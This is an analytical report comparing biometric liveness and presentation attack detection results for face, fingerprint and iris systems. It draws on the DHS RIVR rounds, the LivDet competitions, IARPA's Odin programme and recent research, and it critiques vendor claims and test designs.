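Identy.io's 6% rejection rate applies to iPhones. On Android phones the rate was 3.4%, according to the company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), so a bank whose customers mostly use Android would reach a different verdict from the official one.

The three classes rank attacks by the effort they require, which does not always match how hard they are to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active product stopped all Class A and B attacks, while its passive product stopped all Class C attacks. The passive product failed the APCER threshold, so it must have missed too many Class A or B attacks. A good result against high-effort attacks does not guarantee one against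 simple photographs, so testers need to include both.

The choice among the three leading products depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are attacks, and each applicant gets one try. At the published rates, Identy.io's product would miss no attacks and reject about 6,000 genuine applicants, while Paravision's would miss one or two attacks and reject about 500. Identy.io's would be the better choice only if a missed attack cost the bank more than roughly 3,000 wrongful rejections. That could be true for a service guarding large transfers but is unlikely for an ordinary current account. The calculation also assumes that Identy.io's true miss rate is zero, as published.

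The two DHS rounds cannot be compared to tell whether products improved, because the limits and the entrants changed between them. The anonymous labels also changed, so the tables cannot be matched by label. "P9" was ID R&D's product in the first round and Paravision's in the second.

### Dim light and automatic capture

In the first DHS round, the passive products analyzed well-lit pictures that volunteers had taken under staff supervision. Howard and colleagues, in a study sponsored by DHS, examined how much the results depend on such help. In September 2024, their 634 volunteers took selfies in up to three conditions. The study tested nine passive products, and a product met the benchmark if it rejected less than 3% of genuine users on the phone where it performed worst.

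| Condition | Products within 3% | Median rejection rate | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff help | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0% | 4% |
| Automatic capture, no help | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2% | 8% |
| Low light, with staff help | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4% | 14% |

The medians and averages cover every combination of product and phone. The average is much higher than the median because a few products failed badly.

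In low light, the number of products that met the benchmark fell to one in nine, but the other eight missed it by very different margins. Four rejected 5% to 7% of users on their worst phone, and the other four rejected between 25% and 66%. Only about half the volunteers took part in this condition, so 3% corresponds to around ten people. Some of the products at 5% may therefore have missed the limit by chance, but chance cannot explain a rate of 25%.

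Products also had different weaknesses. The product that rejected up to 66% of users in low light rejected nobody with automatic capture. Another rejected at most 7% in low light but up to 21% with automatic capture. A bank therefore has to test both conditions, using the capture software it plans to deploy.

The phone affected rejection rates almost as much as the vendor did. In the researchers' statistical model, a product one standard deviation better than average would reject 0.3% of users in office light, and one that was one standard deviation worse would reject 6.3%. The equivalent range for phones running the same product was 0.5% to 3.9%. The researchers tested only three of the thousands of phone models that customers own, so even this study probably understates the variation a bank would see.

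Howard and colleagues tested only genuine users, so a detector that accepted every image would have met their benchmark in all three conditions. The study therefore cannot show which products are secure. It does expose an indirect threat to security, because an operator whose product rejects too many people at night may loosen the threshold, and the product will then miss more attacks in good light too.

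### Active against passive

The DHS results appear to show that active products stop more attacks and passive ones turn away fewer customers. In the first round, two of six active products stopped every attack, compared with two of 15 passive ones. In the second, three of six active products and one of 12 passive ones met the APCER threshold.

The numbers are too small to establish whether active products perform better than passive ones. If four passes were distributed at random among the 18 products in the second round, the six active products would get at least three of them about 8% of the time. Vendors' choice of threshold could also explain part of the gap. In the first round, DHS asked for products tuned to reject about 1% of genuine users, and a passive product with a stricter setting would have caught more attacks.

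The two tracks also tested different things. An active product had to guide a volunteer through the whole process, and a volunteer who got confused could be rejected. A passive product in the first round received pictures that staff had already checked. When Howard and colleagues removed that check, the number of passive products within 3% fell from seven to four, so part of the passive advantage comes from the way DHS ran the test.

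The track labels can be misleading. Identy.io competed in the active track, but its press release describes the detection as entirely passive, with no gestures or other actions required of the user. The product controls the camera during capture, so DHS had to test it live. Its success is therefore evidence for controlling the capture, but gives little evidence about asking people to blink or turn their heads.

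Paravision's speed comparison also sets two different measurements side by side. The company advertises its product as about ten times faster than the best active one, at 2.3 seconds compared with 23. The 2.3 seconds cover only the software's analysis of a finished selfie, not the time the customer needs to take it, while the 23 seconds include the time a person needs to use the app.

Active products probably do take longer. In the first round they took 22 to almost 40 seconds on average, and 70% to 92% of volunteers were satisfied with them. But the differences within each track are larger than the difference between the tracks. Paravision's passive product stopped more attacks in the second round than most active ones, and Identy.io's active product rejected fewer people than several passive ones. A buyer should set limits for both kinds of error and consider any product that meets them,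 active or passive.

### Differences by age, sex, race and skin tone

Age had the clearest effect. Biometric Update reports that in the first DHS round, active products wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or older. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of product and phone, so a single bad product cannot explain the difference.

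DHS saw no such consistent pattern among passive products. This suggests that older volunteers had trouble following the instructions or responding in time, and that the detectors were not simply worse at recognising older skin. The comparison is imperfect because staff had helped people take the pictures for the passive test. A bank that uses an active product should still test it with older customers and offer them another way to prove their identity, because letting people try again will not be enough if one older customer in five fails.

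The results for sex, race and skin tone are less clear. Active products showed no consistent differences in the DHS test. For each characteristic, one or two of the 15 passive products showed statistically significant differences. If DHS used the conventional 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 comparisons. That is reassuring about the technology as a whole, but it does not rule out real differences in the products with significant results.

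Ngan and colleagues checked for differences by race and sex in another way. They set each algorithm's threshold to flag 3% of white men and then measured how often it flagged five other groups of genuine users. The results varied between algorithms, with no obvious tendency to flag one group more often. The groups ranged from 9,265 images of white women to 665 of Asian men. A 3% rate would produce only about 20 false alarms in the smallest group, so moderate differences would be hard to detect.

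Complete identity services have shown clearer problems. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, found that two of five commercial services treated groups equitably and two performed worse for certain groups. These services also check documents and match faces, so the differences may not come from PAD. An error at any step can stop a customer from opening an account, so operators should measure rejection by group for the entire process.

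Most of this evidence concerns genuine users. Far less is known about whether people from some groups are easier to impersonate. According to Biometric Update, Idemia announced that its product had stopped every attack in each sex, race and skin-tone group in the first DHS round. That result covers one of the best products and does not show how weaker ones perform across these groups.

### How several vendors can all come first

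DHS published both sets of results without company names, but vendors could reveal which entry was theirs. Those with poor results had little reason to do so. The public announcements therefore come mostly from vendors that did well on at least one measure, and each leads with that measure.

| Vendor and test | What the vendor emphasises | What else the results show |
|---|---|---|
| ID R&D, NIST 2023 | Most top rankings in the categories it entered | Its best algorithm missed 42% of two attack types |
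| Idemia, DHS first round | Stopped every attack | Rejected more than 3% of genuine users, as all active products did |
| ID R&D, DHS first round | Stopped every attack with a passive product | Missed the BPCER limit on one of three phones |
| Paravision, DHS first round | Lowest combined error rate | Its APCER of 3.3% was above 3% |
| Identy.io, DHS second round | Only product to stop every attack | Missed the BPCER threshold |
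| Idemia, DHS second round | Met every PAD threshold | Other products did better on each kind of error |
| Paravision, DHS second round | Only passive product to meet every threshold | An active product missed fewer attacks |
| Incode, DHS second round | Second-lowest APCER among passive products | Missed the APCER threshold |

These claims are compatible because they rank different things. ID R&D counted first places across NIST's categories and also averaged its results over attack types. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* explains the company's later claim. ID R&D's passive product and one other stopped every attack, but the other product rejected too many genuine users on all three phones, while ID R&D's did so only on the iPhone 14.

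Paravision's claim in the first round depends on the sum of two error rates. Its *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* reports a BPCER of 0.3% and an APCER of 3.3%, for a total of 3.6%. Like RIAPAR, this total gives the two errors equal weight.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its product had met all the thresholds in the second round, and Paravision said that its own was the only passive product to do so. Both claims are true. Paravision also said that its product was more secure than "the best-performing active system", by which it meant IDEMIA's, the only active product that met every threshold. But Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* confirms that Identy.io's active product let through no attacks.

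Incode describes itself as one of the top performers, and its passive product did have the second-lowest APCER in its track. If Paravision's comparison is right, that product still missed about one attack in seven, which is too many for any bank to accept.

University tests attract similar publicity. In 2026 the Center for Identification Technology Research organised a benchmark of biometric images with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Jadhav (2026), in *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*, highlights the performance of Mitek, which owns ID R&D, but a buyer still needs the error rates behind that result.

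Vendors' publicity may become easier to check. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS plans to name the vendors in the third round of its rally, so buyers will be able to see which ones performed worst. Until then, buyers can ask a vendor that took part for its label and use it to look up every result for that product, including those the vendor left out of its announcement.

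## Fingerprint sensors: competitions, research programmes and device tests

Most public evidence on fingerprint PAD comes from a university competition, a US research programme and a few tests of ordinary devices. A finger usually touches the sensor, so the results depend heavily on what the sensor measures.

### How a sensor forms the image

Every fingerprint sensor has to distinguish the skin's ridges from the valleys between them. Matsumoto explains in *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers* that optical sensors detect differences in how ridges and valleys reflect light, while capacitive sensors detect differences in capacitance, the ability to hold an electric charge. Ultrasonic sensors, which phone makers can place under the screen, send out sound pulses and measure the echoes.

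A copy must have the right pattern and, depending on the sensor, reflect light, hold charge or return sound roughly as skin does. A copy that deceives an optical reader may not register on a capacitive one, and vice versa. But *Multi-Modal Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Spinoulas, Mirzaalian and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies showing that each major sensing technology is vulnerable to at least one kind of material.

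If an instrument could never have produced an image on a particular reader, its failure reveals nothing about the reader's PAD.

### Artificial fingers, from 2002 to modern phones

In 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues presented artificial fingers to 11 fingerprint devices with optical or capacitive sensors. Matsumoto reports that all 11 accepted them at "extremely high rates" but gives no figure for each device. Nine of the devices accepted a second kind of artificial finger equally often, but two with optical sensors, which seemed to check colour, did not accept it.

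Some of the copies were made with the owners' help, and others without it, from prints left on a surface. The devices are more than twenty years old, so the study is no guide to current acceptance rates. Matsumoto also urged manufacturers to test their products against artificial fingers and publish the results, but many still do not.

The security research group Cisco Talos repeated the exercise in 2020 with phones, laptops, a padlock and two encrypted USB drives. Cisco Talos' *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing* reports 20 tries per device with the team's best copy, and an average success rate of about 80%. The results differed sharply between devices:

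| Device | Result with the best copy |
|---|---|
| MacBook Pro | Unlocked in 95% of tries |
| Padlock | Opened at a rate similar to the other vulnerable devices |
| Five Windows 10 laptops | Never unlocked |
| Two encrypted USB drives | Never unlocked |
| Samsung A70 phone | Never unlocked, but often rejected real fingers too |

The team also unlocked most of the other phones. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers found no major difference in security between sensor types, though their success rate was highest on ultrasonic sensors, the newest type.

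Even if no attack succeeds in 20 independent tries, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 14%. The operating system does the fingerprint comparison on all five Windows laptops, so they provide less evidence than five independent systems would. Cisco Talos warns against concluding that the devices it failed to unlock are safer.

The high success rates also need qualifying, because copies made with the owner's cooperation worked best, and the team spent months and more than 50 trial versions getting the size of the others right. A thief with a stolen phone could not practise like this unless the phone allowed unlimited tries. Apple's devices asked for a PIN after five failures, while Samsung's allowed up to 50 tries with pauses. On an Honor device, the team made more than 70 tries without reaching a limit. A limit matters a great deal when the copy is a first attempt, but a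 copy that works 95% of the time will usually unlock the phone before reaching it.

### The LivDet competitions

The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded LivDet, the International Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, in 2009, and it has run every two years since. In its main track, competitors usually train a detector on a supplied set of genuine and fake fingerprint images, then submit the software for the organisers to test on new images. LivDet is therefore a technology test, and the organisers state on its website that it is not an official quality certification.

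Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, average the results of the three best detectors in each round:

| Round | Detectors entered | Attacks missed | Genuine fingers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 2011 | 3 | 27.0% | 23.5% |
| 2013 | 11 | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | 12 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 17 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
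| 2019 | 12 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | 23 | 27.0% | 1.1% |

Errors fell steeply in 2015, even though the organisers had made the test harder. A neural network won that year for the first time. Errors then fell slowly until 2019, after which the share of missed attacks rose more than fivefold.

The most accurate single detector classified about 95% of images correctly in 2017, according to *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018). The figure was 97.5% in 2023 and 89% in 2025. The sensors, fake fingerprints and rules changed each time, so the drop between 2023 and 2025 does not mean that detectors got worse.

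A smaller track tested complete devices with live volunteers until 2017. Its results show that a reader with a low miss rate across all attack species can still miss far more attacks of one species. The 2017 winner, from the German company Dermalog, missed 1.6% of all attacks and flagged 1.3% of genuine fingers, but it missed 10% of one species. In 2015 the only entrant missed 6.3% overall and 28% of its worst species. The best overall result came in 2013, when an anonymous entrant stopped every attack and flagged only 1.4% of genuine fingers.

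### Materials and sensors the detector has not met

The first three rounds used much the same materials throughout, so a detector could do well by recognising them. The organisers therefore added some unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015, and since 2017 they have kept the training and test materials completely separate. In *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics*, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues cite a study in which the error rates of software-based fingerprint detectors as much as tripled on unseen materials.

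Part of the jump in 2021 has the same cause. That year's training images included no examples from one family of materials, and the two test species related to that family were the hardest to detect. Micheletto and colleagues add that these copies matched their owners' fingerprints well, so the matcher did not make up for the detector's failure.

The skill of the person making the fake fingerprints also affects how easy they are to detect. Detectors in 2017 and 2019 trained on the same materials, yet one test material was very easy to detect in 2017 and about as hard as the others in 2019. In 2017 a novice had made some of the fakes, and some people appeared in both the training and test images, which made that test easier.

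In 2023 the organisers also withheld the identity of two of the four sensors and gave competitors only genuine fingerprints from them. *LivDet2023* (2023) reports that the 17 detectors missed an average of 14.9% of attacks on the known sensors and 39.6% on the unknown ones. On one unknown sensor the average was about 54%, and one detector missed every attack.

The winner, from Peking University, performed much better. It missed 1.6% and 4.4% of attacks on the two unknown sensors, but it wrongly flagged 3.4% and 11.1% of genuine fingers as fake, compared with 0.2% or less on the known sensors. An operator who replaced the reader and kept the software might therefore first notice the change through complaints from genuine users.

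### Consenting owners and covert copies

Laboratories usually make copies of fingerprints with the owner's help, because this gives the best likeness. A real attacker is more likely to work from a print the owner has left behind, and for years such copies seemed less likely to fool a scanner. Micheletto and colleagues compared results from 2011 and 2013 on the same two scanners and concluded that copies from lifted prints were "far from being a real threat".

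They reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, after the organisers had introduced a newer covert technique called ScreenSpoof. The three best detectors missed 17% of the copies made with consent, and 27% once the covert copies were included. All the fakes in the training images were made with the owners' cooperation, so the detectors had not been trained on covert copies.

The 2023 results allow a fairer comparison because both groups of copies on the known sensors used the same materials. On average, the 17 detectors missed about 14% of copies made with consent and 15% of covert ones. On one sensor, the covert copies were easier to detect.

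In 2025 the gap was wide again. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, supplied no training images, so each team had to find its own. Two of the three detectors for contact sensors produced these results:

| Detector | Sensor | Missed, made with consent | Missed, covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | Dermalog | 7.0% | 46.5% |
| JIIOV | GreenBit | 6.5% | 49.3% |
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 8.5% | 14.1% |
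| UNIFESP | GreenBit | 14.8% | 28.2% |

The two groups of copies shared only one material this time, so the covert technique may not explain the whole difference. Even so, testers can no longer assume that copies made with consent are the worst case. A sound test includes both kinds and reports them as separate species.

### Why LivDet began to score the whole system

Until 2019 the main track tested only the detector, although in use a detector works with a matcher. *LivDet in Action* (2019) therefore asked competitors for two scores: the probability that the finger was live, and an integrated score that also reflected whether the finger belonged to the claimed person.

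The 2025 results show what the detector's figures alone would have hidden. The last column adds the two before it to give RIAPAR, the relative rate described earlier:

| System | Attacks the detector missed | Genuine fingers the detector flagged | IAPAR | Genuine users the system rejected | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 1.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 35.6% |
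| Dermalog | 96.2% | 1.0% | 50.7% | 18.8% | 69.5% |

UNIFESP had the most accurate detector and by far the lowest IAPAR, but its system rejected almost everyone. JIIOV had the best balance but still rejected nearly one in five genuine users. Its detector flagged only 1.3% of genuine fingers, so most of those rejections must have come from the matcher or the way the system combined scores. The 2023 winner had the same problem on the known sensors, where it rejected about 15% of genuine users although its detector flagged almost none.

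In another part of the same competition, Dermalog's detector missed only 1% to 3% of the copies made with consent and 40% to 58% of the covert ones. Orrù and colleagues do not explain the difference, so neither set of results is a safe basis for judging the company's products.

The 2025 round also tested digital adversarial examples. On one group of covert copies, JIIOV's miss rate rose from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's fell from 27% to 1%, perhaps because its design differed more from the network the organisers had used to compute the adversarial changes.

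### Odin and the case for extra sensors

The LivDet detectors work only from an ordinary fingerprint image. The Odin programme also explored what a purpose-built sensor could add. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the programme from 2016 to 2021, covering faces, irises and fingerprints. According to IARPA's *Odin*, the final target was to detect 97% of attacks on average with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. IARPA says the methods met or exceeded the programme's goals, but it does not break down the results by trait or species.

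Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST did the testing. Biometric Update's *Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term* gives the size of three government-controlled tests, with all three traits together:

| Test | People | Attack instruments | Biometric trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 392 | 601 | 162,442 |
| May 2019 | 382 | 508 | 156,312 |
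| November 2019 | 699 | 977 | 244,789 |

These tests used far more instruments than a typical certification test, and every attack came from the open literature. The results would be a good guide to known attacks if the error rates for each species were public.

The main published result for fingerprints comes from the University of Southern California, whose prototype reader classified 99.08% of presentations correctly in a three-week test at the Johns Hopkins laboratory. *Sensors and Sensibility* (Bhagi, 2020), the university's own article, reports about 700 participants but does not separate missed attacks from genuine fingers flagged as attacks. If 5% of the presentations had been attacks, a reader could have missed 18% of them and still been 99.08% accurate, provided that it never flagged a genuine finger.

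According to the programme's research papers, the prototype photographs the finger without touching it, using visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. It also shines near-infrared light through the finger and uses a laser to detect blood moving under the skin. Short-wave infrared is useful because skin of every tone reflects it in much the same way, while many artificial materials reflect it differently.

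Spinoulas and colleagues trained the same type of network on these images and on images from a commercial reader. The new images gave better results in most comparisons, which included unseen attacks and a second test site. The researchers attribute the gain to the data rather than the network, and argue that it justifies the cost of the extra hardware. That argument is reasonable for a border gate, but a phone has little room for two cameras, a laser and several lamps.

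In *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods*, Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2020) used 19,711 genuine and 4,339 attack samples from an Odin prototype. The attacks covered 45 species, with an average of fewer than 100 samples each, so even in this large programme, leaving out one species at a time would have had limited statistical meaning. They left out whole groups of similar species instead. This is also a harder test, because the detector has not been trained on species similar to the missing ones.

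### Is the gap closing?

In *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier detector based its decisions mainly on the parts of a print with the clearest ridges. On the parts it neglected, it classified only 57% of samples correctly. The same network reached 85% after retraining on those parts alone, so they did contain useful evidence. The new detector, CFM-Net, therefore measures how clear the ridges are across the image and analyses the unclear areas in more depth.

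The table gives the share of genuine fingers each detector would flag with its threshold set to let through 1% of attacks. All the images come from LivDet 2021.

| What was new in the test | Best earlier detector | CFM-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| Sensor (trained on GreenBit, tested on Dermalog) | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Sensor (trained on Dermalog, tested on GreenBit) | 8.1% | 5.5% |
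| Both (GreenBit to Dermalog) | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| Both (Dermalog to GreenBit) | 14.4% | 24.7% |

Fei and colleagues report a fall from 20.4% to 14.6% on new materials as the improvement, but their results include another earlier detector at 16.2%. In the last row, CFM-Net did worse than its predecessor.

A new sensor is thus becoming manageable if the detector has already been trained on the materials. New materials remain much harder to detect, especially in covert copies. On the Dermalog sensor, if CFM-Net were set to let through only 1% of copies, it would wrongly flag 3.2% of genuine fingers when the copies were made with consent and 30.7% when they were covert, a rate no operator could accept.

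Progress on the 2021 images may also overstate general progress, because researchers have had them for years and can choose designs that happen to suit those images. In the 2025 competition, which used new images, the best-balanced system missed nearly half the covert copies. The gap is still wide enough that a result on familiar materials should carry little weight with a buyer.

### Fingerprints photographed by a phone

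A phone's rear camera can also photograph a fingertip without contact. This leaves no print on a sensor for someone to lift, but the image varies with lighting, angle, distance and background. LivDet held its first contest for contactless systems in 2023, and *Liveness Detection Competition* (2023) describes a test set with six attack species captured on several smartphones.

Detectors that perform well in research tests can make many more errors on new data. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability* reports tests that left out one group of attacks at a time, with error rates below 0.1% at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equal. On a newly captured database, the error rate was 4.14%.

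The contactless track in 2025 had only one entrant, also from Dermalog. On two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, it missed between 0.6% and 4.4% of attacks and rejected at most 1.4% of genuine fingers as fakes. On a Huawei phone, it missed almost no attacks but rejected 93% of genuine fingers. Orrù and colleagues note that its training data included data from some of the test phones but not from the Huawei. A bank that wanted customers to photograph their fingers would have to test the system on each phone model it supports.

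## Iris sensors: lenses, prints and synthetic eyes

Iris PAD has had far fewer public tests than face or fingerprint PAD. The LivDet-Iris organisers know of no other regular evaluation, according to the International Association for Pattern Recognition's *Competitions* page. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few universities and from images taken in near-infrared light.

### What a near-infrared camera records

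Most iris cameras light the eye with near-infrared lamps and record a greyscale image. Melanin, the pigment that makes brown eyes dark, absorbs much less near-infrared light than visible light, so the camera can record fine texture in a dark iris that would look almost uniform in an ordinary photograph.

This choice of light also happens to stop some copies before any detector examines them. A typical phone screen emits only visible light, so an eye displayed on it is nearly invisible to the camera. Some inks also look faint in near-infrared, and an ordinary colour photograph of a brown eye is missing much of the iris texture.

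Other copies still work because they reflect near-infrared light in a pattern. These include some prints and displays, as well as the textured contact lenses that people wear to change the look of their eyes.

In May 2017 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, publicly unlocked a Samsung Galaxy S8 by showing its iris scanner a copy of the owner's eye. A single demonstration proves the phone was vulnerable but does not establish how often the attack works.

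### Which attacks impersonate and which conceal

Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, add a third aim to impersonation and concealment: enrolling an identity that belongs to nobody. The published attack classes lend themselves to different aims:

| Attack class | Usual aim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Printed iris | Impersonation | It reproduces an enrolled person's pattern |
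| Iris on a display | Impersonation | It reproduces an enrolled person's pattern |
| Textured contact lens | Concealment | It covers part of the wearer's own pattern |
| Artificial eye | Concealment or an invented identity | Its pattern usually belongs to nobody |
| Eye of a dead person | Impersonation | The pattern is the dead person's own |
| Computer-generated iris | An invented identity | No living person has the pattern |

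According to *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2024), textured contact lenses are among the most popular concealment attacks in real use, and they hide so much of the iris that matching it against the same eye without the lens almost certainly fails. *Effects of Compression on Attention Based IRIS Presentation Attack Detection* ranks them as the most relevant iris attack because they require few resources and let the wearer behave naturally at the sensor.

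Concealment deserves more weight for iris systems than for phone unlocking. NIST's *IREX 10*, an ongoing test of iris matchers, notes that most flagship deployments search a whole database, for example in prisons, at borders or when an agency distributes aid. Someone who wants to collect the same aid twice only has to go unrecognised. If attack detection misses the disguise, the matcher provides no further protection, because a concealer wants the match to fail.

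### LivDet-Iris from 2013 to 2025

LivDet-Iris began in 2013 as a counterpart to the fingerprint competition. In its main part, entrants' software classifies near-infrared images as genuine or fake. Das and colleagues give the winners' results for the first four rounds, and Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues (2023), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, describe what changed each time:

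| Round | What the test contained | Entrants | Attacks missed | Genuine eyes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Prints and textured lenses | 3 | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| 2015 | The same, with some lens brands absent from training | 4 | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 2017 | The same classes, with more sensors and data suppliers | 3 | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| 2020 | Five classes, with no official training set | 3 | 59.1% | 0.5% |

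Missed attacks have risen because the tests got harder, not because detectors got worse. In 2017, the best entry on familiar attacks missed 0.9% of them and flagged 0.6% of genuine eyes as attacks, according to the survey *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018). On unfamiliar types, the best entry missed 3.6% of attacks but flagged 23.8% of genuine eyes.

The 2020 round is the most informative because Das and colleagues published the error for each class. The test had 5,331 genuine images and 7,101 attacks. Fourteen teams registered, but only three submitted software. The table compares the two leading entries with a detector from Michigan State University that ran outside the competition:

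| Class | Images | Winner | Runner-up | Michigan State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints, missed | 1,049 | 23.6% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Textured lenses, missed | 4,336 | 66.0% | 72.8% | 3.9% |
| Displays, missed | 81 | 9.9% | 53.1% | 1.2% |
| Artificial eyes and altered prints, missed | 541 | 25.7% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Eyes of the dead, missed | 1,094 | 86.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Genuine eyes, flagged | 5,331 | 0.5% | 11.6% | 1.6% |

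The winner, from the University of Santiago in Chile and the company TOC Biometrics, did worst on the eyes of dead people. The runner-up, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD, caught all the dead eyes but missed even more lenses. The organisers ranked entries by an average in which lenses made up 61% of the attacks. ISO/IEC recommend comparing entries on the type of attack each one missed most often. By that measure, Fraunhofer's entry had the lower miss rate, although it also wrongly flagged far more genuine users.

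Michigan State's detector had trained on all five classes, which probably explains most of its lead. Some of its training images also came from the University of Notre Dame and Warsaw University of Technology, which both supplied test images. The result shows how well a detector can do on attack types it has trained on, perhaps helped by the shared image sources.

In 2023 the organisers added computer-generated irises, which made up 6,000 of the 6,832 attack images. Four of the attack images showed textured lenses. Tinsley and colleagues announced two winners. Fraunhofer IGD had the lowest average error when every image was weighted equally (37.31%), and the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture had the lowest when every class was weighted equally (22.15%).

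Neither ranking helps a buyer much. The first depends mostly on digital images that nobody had shown to a sensor, which Tinsley and colleagues consider more likely in injection attacks. The second gives seven classes equal weight, so a single lens image could change the share of missed attacks by 3.6 percentage points. The teams also ran their own software on unlabelled images and submitted the scores, because nobody entered the part in which the organisers would have run it.

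In the latest round, held in 2025, the German company Dermalog won all four evaluations, ahead of half a dozen university entries, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025). Its detector was 99.99% accurate at catching textured lenses made with modern methods. The organisers concluded that the best detectors can now catch advanced lenses. They still consider it hard to detect irises that software has blended from two people, or attacks from a real payment service, such as prints, e-book displays and doll's eyes. The University of Notre Dame (2025) licenses the blended images to other researchers, who can use them to test later detectors.

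### Why unfamiliar lenses stayed hard

Textured lenses had caused trouble for more than a decade before Dermalog's result. A lens alters only a ring in the middle of the image, so the eyelids, lashes and white of the eye are real, and part of the iris may show through the pattern. The detector has to rely on the printed texture, which varies by manufacturer. A network trained on a few brands can learn to recognise those brands without learning what distinguishes lenses in general from irises.

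The 2020 results fit this explanation. A detector from Notre Dame, trained only on genuine eyes and textured lenses, still missed 50.7% of the lenses in the test. Das and colleagues suggest that it handled unknown brands and patterns poorly. The test included only three brands, worn by 88 people, so the result covers a small part of the market.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero found the same weakness in all three of their small networks, using Notre Dame's images from the 2017 round. When the lenses were unfamiliar, the share missed rose from 31% to 48% in the best network, as described earlier, from 35% to 54% in the second and from 36% to 67% in the third. False alarms hardly changed in any network.

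The 2025 organisers warned that finer printing and layered patterns make new lenses harder to tell from a natural iris, and they set out to measure how detectors trained on older images "age". Dermalog's score shows that a detector can avoid this ageing, but not that older products have. The score also comes from a single company whose training data are not public.

### Foundation models and unseen attacks

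Large pretrained models might help compensate for the shortage of iris images. Anand and colleagues tested five of them, including CLIP and DINOv3, on 81,024 near-infrared images. They left one of four categories (textured lenses, prints, computer-generated irises or diseased eyes) out of training at a time, then tested the detector on the omitted category.

With textured lenses removed, the equal error rate approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. To let through only 5% of the lenses, an operator would often have had to flag more than 84% of genuine eyes.

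The same models did much better when the dataset was new but the kinds of attack were familiar. OpenVision, for example, had an error of only 3.1% on the Warsaw images from the 2017 competition, where all the attacks are prints. Low-rank adaptation, the light retraining described earlier, widened this gap. It cut DINOv2's error on the Warsaw images from 7.3% to 1.8%, but raised DINOv3's error on unseen computer-generated irises from 34.8% to 49.7%.

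Anand and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the models' original training, which teaches them to ignore small changes in texture. This helps them recognise objects but discards the traces that reveal a copy. The models performed no better under a different kind of light than against a different kind of attack. When the researchers trained on near-infrared images and tested on visible-light ones, even the best model had an error of 18.1%, and adaptation raised that to 47.7%. A good near-infrared result therefore does not justify using the same software with an ordinary phone camera.

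### Borrowing human attention

If collecting examples of every future attack is impossible, a network might instead learn where people look for signs of one. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) used recordings of where experts and novices looked as they examined iris images. During training, they penalised a network when it relied on different areas from those people had looked at. They left out each of seven attack types in turn, trained 12 networks for each, and measured the share of attacks missed when 1% of genuine eyes were wrongly flagged as attacks.

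| Type left out of training | Ordinary training | With eye-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Prints | 55% | 19% |
| Prints of eyes wearing textured lenses | 23% | 39% |
| Textured lenses | 92% | 86% |
| Artificial eyes | 99% | 63% |
| Computer-generated irises | 98% | 84% |
| Eyes of the dead | 83% | 89% |
| Diseased eyes | 94% | 90% |
| Average | 78% | 67% |

The eye-tracking column shows the best version, which used people's first impressions and discarded stray glances. It improved results for four attack types by a statistically significant amount, and the two increases in error were not significant. Hand-drawn marks did not help on average. Dowling and colleagues suggest that drawing forces people to pick out a few features and leave out subtler ones.

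An average miss rate of 67% is still far too high for security use. The advantage is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the pooled result runs from 42% to 93%. The collection has only 765 images, 198 of them genuine, and a larger set might produce better detectors with either kind of training.

Foundation models were less consistent in this experiment. One configuration of SigLIP2, a model that links images with text, cut the miss rate for textured lenses from 92% to 71% but raised it for prints from 55% to 87%. Using it to stop people from concealing their identity with lenses would therefore have made impersonation with prints easier.

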